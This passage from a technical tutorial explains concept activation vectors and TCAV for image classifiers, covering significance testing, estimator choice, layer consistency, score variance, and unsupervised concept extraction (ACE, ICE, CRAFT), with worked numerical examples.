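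U-ACE does not account for concepts that CLIP itself represents badly, as Piratla and colleagues acknowledge. If CLIP represents a word incorrectly and the classifier's layer happens to reproduce the mistake, the estimated error will be small. The reported scores can also mislead, because Piratla and colleagues rank concepts by the estimated weight divided by its standard deviation. This ratio is near zero both for a concept that the data show to be irrelevant and for one that hardly appears in the probe images. To tell these cases apart, an analyst has to report the weight and its uncertainty separately, along with the number of images that contain the concept.

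## Testing whether a class depends on a named concept

TCAV measures how a classifier's logit responds to a concept the analyst chose. By contrast, a linear model of human labels shows which concepts accompany the classifier's decisions, but uses nothing from inside the classifier.

### From examples to a score

Kim and colleagues run the network on the concept examples and the reference examples and record the activations f(x) at one layer. In a convolutional layer, they combine the activations of all units at all positions into one vector, so a layer with 512 units on a 7 × 7 grid gives 25,088 numbers per image. They then train a linear classifier on these activations to tell the two sets apart. The CAV, written v, has length 1, is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary in activation space, and points towards the concept examples.

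The next step uses the class examples. Let h(a) be the logit of the class as a function of the layer's activations a. The sensitivity of the logit to the concept at an input x is the directional derivative

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The TCAV score is then

TCAV = (number of class examples with S(x) > 0) / (number of class examples)

Suppose a layer has only two activations, the CAV for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8), and the class examples are five zebra photographs.

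| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra logit | Sensitivity to "striped" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 |
| 2 | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.04 |
| 3 | (−0.5, 0.2) | −0.3 + 0.16 = −0.14 |
| 4 | (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 |
| 5 | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.06 − 0.08 = −0.02 |

Three of the five sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.6.

The score ignores the size of the sensitivities. Photograph 2 counts as much as photograph 4, although its sensitivity is fifty times smaller. If the gradient for photograph 2 were (0.2, −0.2), its sensitivity would be −0.04 and the score would drop to 0.4, while the mean sensitivity would fall only from 0.576 to 0.56. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use a measure that accounts for size. Since the analyst has to compute the sensitivities anyway, reporting their mean or a histogram next to the score takes little extra work.

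TCAV counts a sensitivity of exactly zero as not positive, so it can miss a concept that the class depends on. Suppose the zebra logit rises with the amount of stripes up to a certain level and then stays flat. Most zebra photographs contain plenty of stripes. If every zebra photograph is above that level, the TCAV score is 0, even though removing the stripes would lower the logit. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) mentions an extension that addresses this by combining the gradients at points between a baseline and the input's activations.

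A higher logit also does not always make the class more likely, because the prediction depends on how the logits compare. If a step towards "striped" raises the zebra logit by 0.5 and the tiger logit by 0.8, TCAV counts the step in favour of zebra, although it moves the prediction towards tiger. This matters for the diabetic retinopathy model that Kim and colleagues tested, which grades images from 0 to 4. On grade 1 images, one type of aneurysm had a relatively high score for grade 1, although doctors associate it with grade 2. The model also often graded these images as 2, and Kim and colleagues consider the two findings consistent. But a feature that only raised the grade 1 logit would make this mistake less common. Explaining the mistake would require measuring how sensitive the difference between the grade 1 and grade 2 logits is to the concept.

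### Comparing the score with chance

Any two sets of photographs yield a CAV, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random reference examples. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5, with a stricter threshold to correct for multiple testing. In one layer of GoogleNet, an image classifier, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebra, but it failed this test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important texture for zebra.

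Random CAVs score 0.5 on average because swapping the two random sets reverses the CAV, which turns a score of s into 1 − s, as long as no sensitivity is exactly zero. A single random CAV can still score far from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) describes the extreme case. In ResNet-50, the steps after the last convolutional layer are all linear, so the gradient at that layer is the same for every input and each CAV scores exactly 0 or 1. A meaningless CAV would score 1 half the time. Nicolson and colleagues do not run TCAV on such layers.

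Others have changed the test. Nicolson and colleagues compare a concept's scores with those of CAVs trained on two random sets, using a t-test that allows unequal variances. In *Concept-Based Explainability for an EEG Transformer Model*, Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2023) applied TCAV to a network that classifies recordings of brain activity. Their scores clearly did not follow the normal distribution that the t-test assumes, so they used a rank-based test.

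All of these tests vary the reference examples but keep the same concept examples, so they can't detect a flaw in the concept examples. If every photograph of something striped was taken outdoors, each of the 500 CAVs will contain the same mixture of "striped" and "outdoors", and the scores may still be consistent and highly significant.

Inspecting the CAV itself is more likely to reveal such a mixture. Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by how closely their activations aligned with a CAV for "CEO", and the top three showed pinstripes. An analyst can rank unrelated photographs the same way with the CAV for "striped" and see whether the top ones show stripes or just outdoor scenes.

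Madsen and colleagues checked their procedure with concepts whose effects they could predict. Their network had to distinguish left-fist movements from right-fist movements. For the class "left fist", the scores were significantly above 0.5 when they used recordings of left-fist movements as the concept, and significantly below 0.5 when they used recordings of right-fist movements. They also defined concepts by the part of the brain with the most unusual activity. The motor area of the right hemisphere, which controls the left hand, had a positive effect at all five layers they tested, while the primary visual area had no significant effect at any layer.

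### What the reference examples decide

Kim and colleagues call a CAV relative when its reference examples show rival concepts, such as dots and meshes for "striped", instead of random photographs. Many of their published scores, including the one for zebras, come from relative CAVs.

A relative score compares one concept's effect on a class with another's, so it can be high even when both concepts lower the class's logit. Suppose the CAV is the difference between the average activations of the two sets. For a given zebra photograph, the sensitivity to "striped rather than dotted" is then the sensitivity to "striped rather than random" minus the sensitivity to "dotted rather than random". If these two are −1 and −3, the relative sensitivity is +2. A high relative score shows that stripes raise the zebra logit more than dots do, or lower it less. An analyst who wants to claim that stripes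 count in favour of zebra also needs the score against random photographs.

### What the class examples decide

The score is an average over the class examples, so it depends on their mix. Suppose the sensitivity to "striped" is positive for every zebra photographed on grassland and negative for every zebra in a zoo. With 90% grassland photographs, the score is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

With equal numbers of both kinds of photograph, the score is 0.5. The network and the CAV are the same in both cases. An analyst with the even mix would conclude from the significance test that stripes have no effect on the class, although stripes affect the logit in every photograph.

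If the groups are known, the analyst can compute a score for each group and report its share of the class examples. If they are unknown, the analyst can sort the class examples by sensitivity and look at both ends of the list. In this example, one end would show grassland and the other fences.

A low score for one class is not evidence of a high score for another. Madsen and colleagues found that signals caused by eye movements counted against "left fist" in a network whose only other class was "right fist". They point out that this does not make eye movements evidence for "right fist", because they computed the score only over left-fist recordings. Eye movements add noise, so they might count against the correct class in both sets of recordings.

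### Two ways to estimate the direction

As in the small model of the first section, the normal vector of a classifier can differ from the direction in which the activations move when the concept appears. Pahde and colleagues call the classifier's vector a filter and propose a pattern-based CAV instead. A filter predicts the concept label t from the activations a. A pattern is the result of predicting each activation from the label:

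pattern = cov(a, t) / var(t)

If t is 1 for concept examples and 0 for reference examples, the pattern equals the difference of the two sets' means.

The scale of the activations also affects the two vectors differently. If one activation becomes a thousand times larger, so does its entry in the difference of means, as it should, but its weight in a logistic regression without a penalty becomes a thousand times smaller. In experiments by Pahde and colleagues, rescaling the activations before training brought the classifier's vector closer to the true direction, but the difference of means was still closer.

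These errors carry over to TCAV. In one toy example, a linear model has the weights (1, −1) and the concept moves the activations along (1, 1), so adding the concept does not change the logit. The pattern-based CAV correctly gave a sensitivity of 0 whatever the direction of the noise, while the sensitivity from the classifier's vector depended on the noise. Because the model is linear, any nonzero sensitivity gives a TCAV score of exactly 0 or 1.

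Pahde and colleagues also tested real networks on computer-generated pictures of birds. They defined each of ten classes by one body part, such as a particular wing or beak, and chose the other parts at random, so an accurate network had to use the defining part. They measured how far the TCAV score was from 0.5. Because the score ranges from 0 to 1, the best possible result was a distance of 0.5. At the last convolutional layer of VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, pattern-based CAVs reached this maximum, but CAVs from four types of linear model did not. With ResNet18, all five types of CAV reached it.

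This measure is lenient because it ignores the sign. A score of 0 gets the maximum value, even though it would mean that the wing counts against the class it defines. The result for ResNet18 may also come from the choice of layer. If only linear steps follow that layer, as in ResNet-50, every score is 0 or 1, so every CAV gets the maximum.

A more demanding test is to use the CAV to remove a feature from the network. Pahde and colleagues added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in a collection of skin photographs, so that networks would learn to rely on it. They then trained the networks further with a penalty on the squared sensitivity to the timestamp's CAV. If the CAV is accurate, this should stop the networks from relying on the timestamp. On test images that all had a timestamp, ResNet18's accuracy was 54% without the correction, 59% with a CAV from a support vector machine and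 73% with the pattern-based CAV.

On images without a timestamp, the pattern-based version of the correction lowered accuracy from 84% to 76%, while the support vector machine version lowered it to 82%. The pattern-based version therefore probably removed some useful information as well. It also did worse than logistic regression on altered hand X-rays where brightness was the planted feature. ResNet18 reached 67% accuracy on these images with the pattern and 74% with a CAV from logistic regression.

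The difference of means is robust only to noise that is unrelated to the concept. Suppose one activation is 1 when an image contains stripes and another is 1 when it contains grass. Grass appears in 80% of the concept examples and 20% of the reference examples. The difference of means is (1, 0.6), which is 31 degrees from the stripe direction. A support vector machine gives the stripe direction, (1, 0), because stripes alone separate the two sets perfectly. Pahde and colleagues leave correlated concepts to future work.

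For TCAV, the difference of means is the better default if the two sets have similar backgrounds. Pahde and colleagues note that a classifier may still be better for detecting whether an image contains the concept. An analyst can easily compute both vectors from the same activations. A large angle between them suggests strong noise in the activations or a correlated feature in the examples.

### Scores that differ between layers

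Each CAV belongs to one layer, which the analyst has to choose. Kim and colleagues found that scores changed with depth. The effect of a race concept on the class "ping-pong ball" grew stronger towards the output, whereas texture affected "zebra" in earlier layers.

Nicolson and colleagues examined whether CAVs for the same concept in two layers can be equivalent. They call two vectors consistent if adding the first to the earlier layer's activations always has the same effect as adding the second to the later layer's. Many networks contain a step between layers that replaces negative activations with 0. Adding 1 to an activation of 3 before this step raises the output from 3 to 4, but adding 1 to an activation of −3 leaves the output at 0, so no single vector added after the step can match both effects. They prove that consistent vectors exist only if the computation between the layers is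 linear, apart from a component that repeats with exactly the CAV as its period, which is unlikely in practice.

They tested how this affects TCAV using Elements, a dataset they generated in which every image contains four shapes with varying colours and textures. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive effect at one layer and a negative effect at the next. The classifiers for shape concepts were more than 93% accurate on new images at every layer they used, so poor CAV accuracy does not explain the contradiction. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, stripes seemed to raise the logits of "tiger" and "leopard" at the latest layer they tested, but not at earlier layers.

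To measure how common this is, they use the share p of layers at which a concept scores higher than the average random CAV:

consistency = |2p − 1|

Consistency is 1 if the effect has the same direction in all layers and 0 if the layers are evenly split. It averaged 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for 96 concept-class pairs in ResNet-50. But 23% of the pairs in Elements and 14% in ResNet-50 had a consistency of 0.5 or less. For the eight layers tested in ResNet-50, that means the effect in at least two layers had the opposite direction from the others.

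Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing CAVs at several layers. A claim about the whole network is more credible when the layers agree. If they disagree, the analyst can only describe the effect at each layer, and choosing the layer with the most plausible score would defeat the purpose of the test.

### Related concepts

A CAV may also respond to concepts other than the one in its name, which Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. They trained one network on images in which colour, shape and texture were independent, and another on images in which only triangles could be red. They then tested the class "striped triangles", which is not defined by colour. In the first network, only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers, but in the second, "red" did too.

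They attribute the high score for "red" to its CAV having become more similar to the CAV for "triangle", and consider it unlikely that the network uses colour, because the second network made no mistakes on the 2,374 test images with striped triangles. This shows that the network does not need red, but it may still treat red as weak evidence for a triangle, which would be sensible given its training images. Images with striped red squares could settle the question because they contain red but no triangle.

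To find entangled concepts, Nicolson and colleagues compute the cosine between every pair of CAVs and compare the results with what they know about the concepts. Concepts that exclude each other often had negative cosines. Moving towards "red" therefore also meant moving away from "blue" and "green", so a high score for "red" can partly reflect the absence of the other colours.

### Position in the image

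In a convolutional layer, a CAV has separate entries for each position in the image. It can therefore represent "stripes on the left" if the concept examples mostly have stripes there. Nicolson and colleagues make this visible by calculating the length of the CAV at each position:

length at position (i, j) = √( Σ_d v(i, j, d)² )

where d runs over the units of the layer. Positions where this length is near zero hardly affect the TCAV score. When the concept appeared all over the image, the average map over many CAVs was even. Individual CAVs still had uneven maps that changed with the random reference examples, which is another reason not to rely on a single CAV.

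An analyst can also deliberately make a CAV depend on position. For the class "striped triangles on the left", Nicolson and colleagues trained CAVs on images with stripes only on the left or only on the right. The "stripes on the left" CAVs had high scores, while the scores for "stripes on the right" were often no different from those of random CAVs. The test correctly showed that the network's response depends on where the stripes are, which a single CAV for stripes would not have revealed.

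### A case from skin-cancer diagnosis

Nicolson and colleagues applied these checks to a ResNet-50 they had trained to recognise melanoma. They used twelve clinical concepts, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, and three features that should not affect the diagnosis: dark corners, dark borders and a ruler in the picture. For each concept they had 70 images and trained 30 CAVs.

With random skin images as reference examples, the classifiers for the clinical concepts were only 50–65% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. When Nicolson and colleagues instead used images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept, accuracy rose to 60–75%.

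The CAV for regular blood vessels was more similar to the one for irregular vessels than to any other, with a cosine of 0.11 compared with zero or less for the rest. This is a problem because one would expect CAVs for opposite concepts to point in different directions. Many other pairs of opposites showed the same pattern, which disappeared with random reference examples. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the pattern arose because both concepts in a pair shared the same reference examples. Each CAV would then partly represent "different from those images" instead of the concept in its name.

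They conclude that neither set of clinical CAVs gives meaningful scores. But an analyst who looked only at the scores would probably have concluded that the network reasons like a doctor. Irregular features had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and many scores agreed across layers whichever reference examples were used.

The CAVs for the other three features were 80–90% accurate, but the results were still unclear. The CAV for dark borders depended mainly on the top of the image. Flipping the example images at random made the CAVs more accurate and produced significant scores at more layers. Even so, the ruler counted towards melanoma at one layer and against it at another, although the two CAVs differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point.

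### Concepts that do not follow one direction

A CAV also requires that a flat boundary can separate images with the concept from images without it. Crabbé and van der Schaar give an example where this fails even though the network separates its classes perfectly. The activations of tigers, lions, zebras and cows form four clusters at the corners of a square, with the two striped animals at opposite corners. A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, but it can't separate tigers and zebras from lions and cows.

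Their alternative is the concept activation region, an area of activation space that can have a curved boundary and consist of several parts. They define it through a kernel κ, a function that is larger the closer two points are. At any point a, the concept density is

ρ(a) = average of κ(a, concept examples) − average of κ(a, reference examples)

A concept's region is where examples of the concept are more concentrated than other examples. In practice, a kernel-based support vector machine draws the boundary, because it does not need to compare each new point with every example. These classifiers recognised concepts in new inputs more accurately than linear ones, especially at later layers.

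The TCAR score is the share of class examples whose activations lie inside the region. Crabbé and van der Schaar compared it with the share of class examples that have the concept according to human labels. Across class-concept pairs, the correlation was 1.00 for handwritten digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for bird species. For the TCAV score, the correlations were 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52.

They take this as evidence that TCAR gives better explanations, but the comparison favours TCAR. TCAR measures how common a concept is among the class examples, as far as the layer encodes it, without using the logit. TCAV measures how the logit responds to the concept, which need not match how common the concept is. In the coin-toss example from the first section, the TCAR score for "heads" would be about 0.5, matching the labels, even though the model does not use the toss. Measuring sensitivity to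 a concept with a curved boundary requires a direction that can change from one input to the next, and Crabbé and van der Schaar also describe how to extend CAVs to such boundaries.

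## Deciding how many examples and repeated runs a score needs

A CAV depends on which reference photographs are sampled, so a second sample can change the TCAV score. In the example with five zebra photographs, the CAV for "striped" was (0.6, 0.8) and the score was 0.6. Suppose the analyst draws new reference photographs and the CAV becomes (0.8, 0.6), which is 16 degrees away. The five gradients now give sensitivities of 1.1, 0.10, −0.28, 2.2 and 0.02, and the score rises to 0.8. The score rises only because the sensitivity of photograph 5 moves from −0.02 to 0.02, while the mean sensitivity rises by only 9%.

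An analyst with a limited number of examples can use them all to train one CAV, or divide them among several CAVs and average the scores. Two papers from 2026 give conflicting advice on this choice.

### How quickly a CAV settles

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, hold the concept examples fixed and draw N reference examples at random from the training data. This is common practice because labelled concept examples are scarce (about 50 per concept in Broden) and random photographs are plentiful. They define the variability of a CAV as the sum of the variances of its entries over repeated draws.

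For a CAV computed as a difference of means, only the reference mean varies, so

variability = V / N

where V is the sum of the variances of the activations across single reference examples. Ten times as many reference examples cut the variability to a tenth and the typical error to about a third. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that CAVs from logistic regression follow the same 1/N rate when N is large. The proof assumes that the CAV approaches some fixed direction as N grows, which they check empirically. The sensitivity of an input is the product of the CAV and a fixed gradient, so its variance also falls as 1/N.

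They tested values of N from 10 to 300. For each value, they computed 50 CAVs from separate draws, measured how much the CAVs varied, and repeated the whole procedure ten times. The experiments covered image classifiers, a model that predicts income from a table of personal data, language models, and models that combine images with text.

They conclude that variability fell roughly as 1/N throughout. The curves they fitted, which have the form a/N + b, show large differences between the estimators. The constant b is a floor that more reference examples do not lower. These are the fits for one layer of ResNet-50:

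| Estimator | Fitted variability | At N = 10 | At N = 300 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 7.24/N + 0.011 | 0.73 | 0.035 | 21-fold |
| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.100 | 0.87 | 0.126 | 7-fold |
| Support vector machine | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 0.79 | 0.498 | 1.6-fold |

If variability fell exactly as 1/N, where N is the number of reference examples, using thirty times as many examples would reduce it 30-fold. With the support vector machine, the default in the original TCAV code, that increase removed little more than a third of the variability. This doesn't contradict the theory, which describes what happens as N grows without limit, but most analysts work with a few hundred examples.

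The concept examples are a sample too. Schnoor and colleagues treat both sets as random, and for the difference of means the variability is then

V_c / n + V_r / N

where n is the number of concept examples and V_c and V_r are the values of V for the two sets. Suppose V_c and V_r are equal and n is 50. Raising N from 50 to 1,000 lowers the variability from 0.040V to 0.021V, and even an unlimited supply of reference examples can't bring it below 0.020V. Past a few hundred reference examples, it is therefore better to spend time on finding more concept examples. Wenkmann and Garreau confirmed in separate experiments that larger concept sets make the CAV more stable.

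### The cost of each estimator

Repeated runs take a lot of compute if each one trains a classifier on a very large layer. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) avoids the training by using the vector from the mean of all examples to the mean of the concept examples. This vector is the difference of means multiplied by a constant, so it has the same direction as the pattern-based CAV of the previous section.

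In tests on several image networks, with 60 concept images and 60 random images per CAV, FastCAV was on average 46 times faster than a support vector machine and up to 64 times faster. With n examples and d activations, FastCAV's computing time grows as nd, while that of the support vector machine grows as n²d when d is larger than n. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has 100,352 activations, and some recent networks have over a million in one layer.

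Schmalwasser and colleagues also show that the two methods find the same direction when the activations of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread in every direction and nearly all examples lie on the classifier's margin. They call these assumptions strong. The small model in the first section violates them because the light shifts both activations together, so the two directions differ there. FastCAV's speed therefore justifies using it only where the difference of means is the right estimator.

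### Why the score can remain unstable

A better CAV does not always give a more stable TCAV score. If an input's true sensitivity (its value with unlimited examples) is exactly zero, the estimate is equally likely to be positive or negative, however small the error becomes, so whether the input counts as positive in the score remains random.

When an input's sensitivity is near zero, the sign of its estimate settles slowly as N grows. Suppose the true sensitivity is 0.02 and the estimate has a standard deviation of 1/√N. The sign is wrong in 42% of draws with N = 100, and in 2% with N = 10,000. Many of these borderline inputs can change sign together because every class example shares the same CAV. If they make up 10% of the class and all flip the same way, the score changes by 0.1.

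Wenkmann and Garreau report that in most settings the variance of the TCAV score hardly changes as N grows, and attribute this largely to borderline inputs. Their fitted curves are more mixed. For logistic regression in one layer of a text classifier, the standard deviation of the score falls from 0.24 at N = 10 to 0.15 at N = 300 and then levels off. With the difference of means in the same layer, it falls from 0.21 to 0.04 and does not visibly level off. The variability of the logistic-regression CAV also levels off in that layer, so part of the instability probably comes from the estimator rather than from the inputs.

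### Averaging several runs

Averaging the scores of s independent runs divides the variance by s, with or without borderline inputs. Wenkmann and Garreau tested this by dividing 2,000 reference images into more and more subsets, with one CAV per subset. The average score became more stable as the number of subsets rose, even though each CAV used fewer images.

Their advice therefore depends on the purpose. For a stable direction, such as one used to remove a feature from the network, they recommend the difference of means and as many reference examples as possible in a single CAV. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend several runs with a modest number of examples each.

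The number of runs needed depends on the layer and the estimator, because both affect the variance. An analyst can estimate it from a pilot. If ten pilot runs have a standard deviation of 0.15 and the average should have a standard error of 0.03, the analysis needs (0.15 / 0.03)² = 25 runs. The extra runs take fairly little compute, since the gradients of the class examples do not depend on the CAV and the analyst has to compute them only once.

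### One CAV with a smoother vote

Schnoor and colleagues advise against dividing the examples. They compute a single CAV from all of them and replace each input's yes/no vote with a number between 0 and 1. Their method, α-TCAV, first divides the sensitivity S by its standard deviation τ over repeated samples:

t = S / τ

Each input's vote is Φ(t), the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and the score is the average vote. An input with S = 0.02 and τ = 0.05 has t = 0.4, so its vote is about 0.66. TCAV would count the same input as 1.

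For the difference of means, τ is easy to estimate. The analyst multiplies the gradient of one class example by the activations of each concept and reference example, which gives one number per example. S is the difference between the two groups' means, and τ is the usual standard error of that difference:

τ² = (variance among concept examples) / n + (variance among reference examples) / N

In the opening example, let τ be 0.05 for photograph 5 and let the CAV's error be equally large in every direction. Photograph 5's vote then changes from 0.34 to 0.66 instead of from 0 to 1. The class score changes from 0.65 to 0.72, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 for TCAV.

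Φ(t) is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive if the estimate is normally distributed around the true value with a known τ, and if the analyst considered all values of the true sensitivity equally plausible before seeing the data. Even a tiny positive sensitivity gets a vote near 1 if the sample is large enough to measure it precisely, so the vote does not measure how strongly the concept affects the logit.

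Schnoor and colleagues also propose a flatter vote, Φ(t/√(s − 1)), which has the same expected value as the average of s runs. For five runs, this is Φ(t/2). The table shows what their model implies for a single input when all methods use the same total number of examples.

| Method | Expected vote if the true sensitivity is τ | Variance if the true sensitivity is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| One CAV, yes/no vote | 0.84 | 0.250 |
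| Five CAVs, yes/no votes averaged | 0.67 | 0.050 |
| One CAV, vote Φ(t) | 0.76 | 0.083 |
| One CAV, vote Φ(t/2) | 0.67 | 0.032 |

The true sensitivity in the middle column is positive, so a perfect measurement would give a vote of 1. Dividing the examples makes each CAV noisier, which moves the expected vote towards 0.5. The flatter vote has the same bias as the average of five runs but about a third less variance.

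The variances in the last column do not depend on the number of examples. Smoothing lowers the plateau for exactly neutral inputs but does not remove it, because t keeps the same spread however small τ becomes. The mean sensitivity has no such plateau, which is another reason to report it next to the score.

### The test on bird photographs

Schnoor and colleagues tested the methods on CUB, a collection of bird photographs with labelled attributes. They kept a pretrained ResNet-18 fixed, trained a classifier on its output, and examined ten attributes and ten bird classes with 40, 160 and 400 examples. They redrew the examples 250 times for each setting and repeated the experiment with three networks.

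The ordinary TCAV score from a single CAV was always the most variable. The flatter vote was the least variable and stayed close to the average of five runs, as the theory predicts. For every method, the variance of the class scores fell with more examples, though more slowly than 1/N, so the plateau did not dominate here.

Smoothing hardly changed the order of the concepts. The ranking from Φ(t) was almost identical to TCAV's, and the flatter vote almost reproduced the ranking from five averaged runs. The choice of vote matters little to an analyst who only wants to know which of several clearly different concepts scores highest.

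The method's developers ran the experiment on one dataset and one architecture. They checked whether the votes predicted the sign of the sensitivity under a CAV from a separate reference sample. Good agreement shows that the method estimates this CAV's result well, but it is no evidence that the CAV represents the attribute.

### Choosing between the two

The two papers agree that a stable direction requires training one CAV on all the examples and that a single yes/no TCAV score is the least reliable option. They disagree about the class score. Wenkmann and Garreau want to minimise its variance and compare several runs with one run, using yes/no votes in both cases. Schnoor and colleagues also include the smooth vote in the comparison and take the bias towards 0.5 into account.

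For a difference-of-means CAV, a single CAV with smooth votes is better than averaging, because it gives the result expected from averaging, but with less variance and no repeated runs. Averaging is safer if the estimates are far from normally distributed, or if the CAV comes from a classifier for which τ is hard to estimate. Reports of an averaged score should include the number of examples per run, because using fewer examples pulls the average towards 0.5.

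### What the significance test rules out

Repeated runs also supply the data for TCAV's significance test. In Kim and colleagues' t-test, every run uses the same concept examples, so even a meaningless concept can get consistent scores.

Suppose the "concept" is a set of 50 random photographs. By chance, their mean activations differ a little from the average of all photographs. Every run uses the same 50 photographs, so this difference biases every CAV in the same direction. If 30 runs have a mean score of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error is 0.009, and a t-test rejects a score of 0.5 with near certainty. Yet if the scores of unrelated random CAVs are normally distributed around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, about 62% of them are at least as far from 0.5 as 0.6 is.

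Nicolson and colleagues prefer a comparison with random CAVs, which corrects for a random average that differs from 0.5. But it is still a test of two means, so it has the same weakness with enough runs.

In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) use a permutation test instead. They shuffle the labels "concept" and "not concept" among the examples, compute a new CAV and score, and repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffled scores that are at least as far from neutral as the real score. More shuffles make the p-value more precise without making a weak effect look stronger.

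Pfau and colleagues tried both tests on concepts they chose because they seemed unrelated to the class: colours for "apron" and textures for "great white shark". TCAV's t-test found every concept significant. The permutation test gave a significant result in 5% of the colour tests and 13% of the texture tests, and in none after a correction for multiple testing. The comparison is weakened because nobody knows whether the network really ignores colour when it recognises aprons, and because Pfau and colleagues also changed the score, replacing the gradient with a fixed-size step along the CAV.

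A significant t-test rules out the choice of reference examples as the only reason the average score differs from 0.5. A significant permutation test also shows that a random division of the same images would rarely give such an extreme score. Neither test shows that the CAV represents the concept it is named after, because any real difference between the two sets of images can produce a significant result.

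### When more runs do not help

A biased set of concept examples shifts the score in the same direction in every run, so averaging more runs doesn't remove the error. Suppose the bias shifts a score by 0.1 and a single run has a standard deviation of 0.15. The typical total error over s runs is √(0.1² + 0.15²/s), which is 0.18 for one run, 0.104 for 25 runs and 0.100 for 500. Going from 25 to 500 runs lowers the p-value but barely reduces the error.

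In the bird experiment, some attributes are more common in certain species, so a CAV that compares all birds that have an attribute with all birds that lack it partly represents the species. For comparison, Schnoor and colleagues computed a balanced CAV by taking the difference within each species and averaging the results. The share of inputs with positive sensitivity often differed considerably between the two CAVs. The error of some smoothed scores, measured against the balanced CAV, rose slightly with more examples, as the estimates converged on the direction that included the species.

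The same correction works for the earlier example, in which grass appeared in 80% of the striped photographs and 20% of the others. The overall difference of means was (1, 0.6). Comparing striped with unstriped photographs separately, with grass and without grass, gives a difference of (1, 0) in both cases, so the average is also (1, 0).

This requires the analyst to suspect grass, label it, and find photographs of all four combinations. The analyst can guard against unsuspected biases by collecting a second set of concept examples from a different source and comparing the two scores. Adding more photographs from the original source would make the CAV more stable, but, as Wenkmann and Garreau point out, a larger set can still represent the concept badly.

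## Extracting concepts from the data without labels

Extraction methods find concepts without the hand-picked examples that TCAV requires. Some cut images of a single class into pieces and group the pieces by their activations. Others train one dictionary, a set of concept directions, on activations from every class. The results of both approaches depend heavily on the choice of images, because features that always appear together tend to be extracted as one concept.

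### Clustering pieces of a class's images

Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced ACE, a method that finds its own concept examples and then passes them to TCAV. Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023), in *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*, break it down into five steps:

1. Divide each image of the class into segments of similar colour, at several resolutions.
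2. Pad each segment to a rectangle with the average pixel value and enlarge it to the network's input size.
3. Run the network on the enlarged segments and group their activations at one layer with k-means, which assigns each segment to the nearest of a fixed number of cluster centres.
4. Build random sets of images for comparison.
5. Compute a TCAV score for each cluster.

*ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, samples 50 images per class by default and divides each image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. That gives up to 7,250 segments, which k-means sorts into 10 clusters. The review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) notes that the centre of a cluster can serve as the concept's direction.

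ACE also discards outliers. In an example from Ghorbani and colleagues, nearly every picture of a police van contains asphalt, so asphalt forms a cluster. Grass appears in only one picture, and ACE removes it as unrelated to the class. Discarding outliers makes the clusters tidier, but it also makes the concepts depend on which images are sampled. If half the vans were parked on grass, grass would form a cluster too, even though the network would be the same. A feature that strongly affects the logit but appears in only 2% of the class's images would show up in about one image out of 50, so ACE would probably discard it.

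### Factorising the activations

K-means assigns each segment to exactly one cluster, even if the segment shows both stripes and grass. Invertible Concept-based Explanations (ICE) and a later method, CRAFT, allow mixtures. Both use non-negative matrix factorisation. Let A be a matrix with one row of activations for each piece of an image. The method looks for two smaller matrices such that

A ≈ UW, with no negative entries in U or W

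Each row of W is a concept direction, and each row of U gives the amount of every concept in one piece of an image. According to Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, ICE treats each position in a convolutional layer's grid as a piece, while CRAFT cuts out square patches of the image and runs the network on each.

Suppose a layer has three activations. The first two rise with the amount of stripes in a patch, and the third rises with the amount of grass. Four patches have the activations shown in the table, and the analyst asks for two concepts.

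| Patch | Amount of (1, 1, 0) | Amount of (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| (4, 4, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 3) | 0 | 3 |
| (2, 2, 3) | 2 | 3 |

The factorisation is exact and separates stripes from grass. It is also the only exact solution, apart from changes to the order and scale of the concepts. If negative entries were allowed, there would be others, such as one with the concepts (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1). The grass patch (0, 0, 3) would then be 1.5 times the first concept minus 1.5 times the second, and a negative amount of a concept is hard to interpret.

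K-means gives a different result for the same four patches. The best split into two clusters groups the mixed patch with the grass patch, which puts the centres at (3, 3, 0) and (1, 1, 3). The "grass" centre therefore contains some stripes and lies 25 degrees from the true grass direction. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that many extraction methods all approximate the activations by combinations of a few directions, but under different constraints. The concepts extracted from the same images therefore depend on the method.

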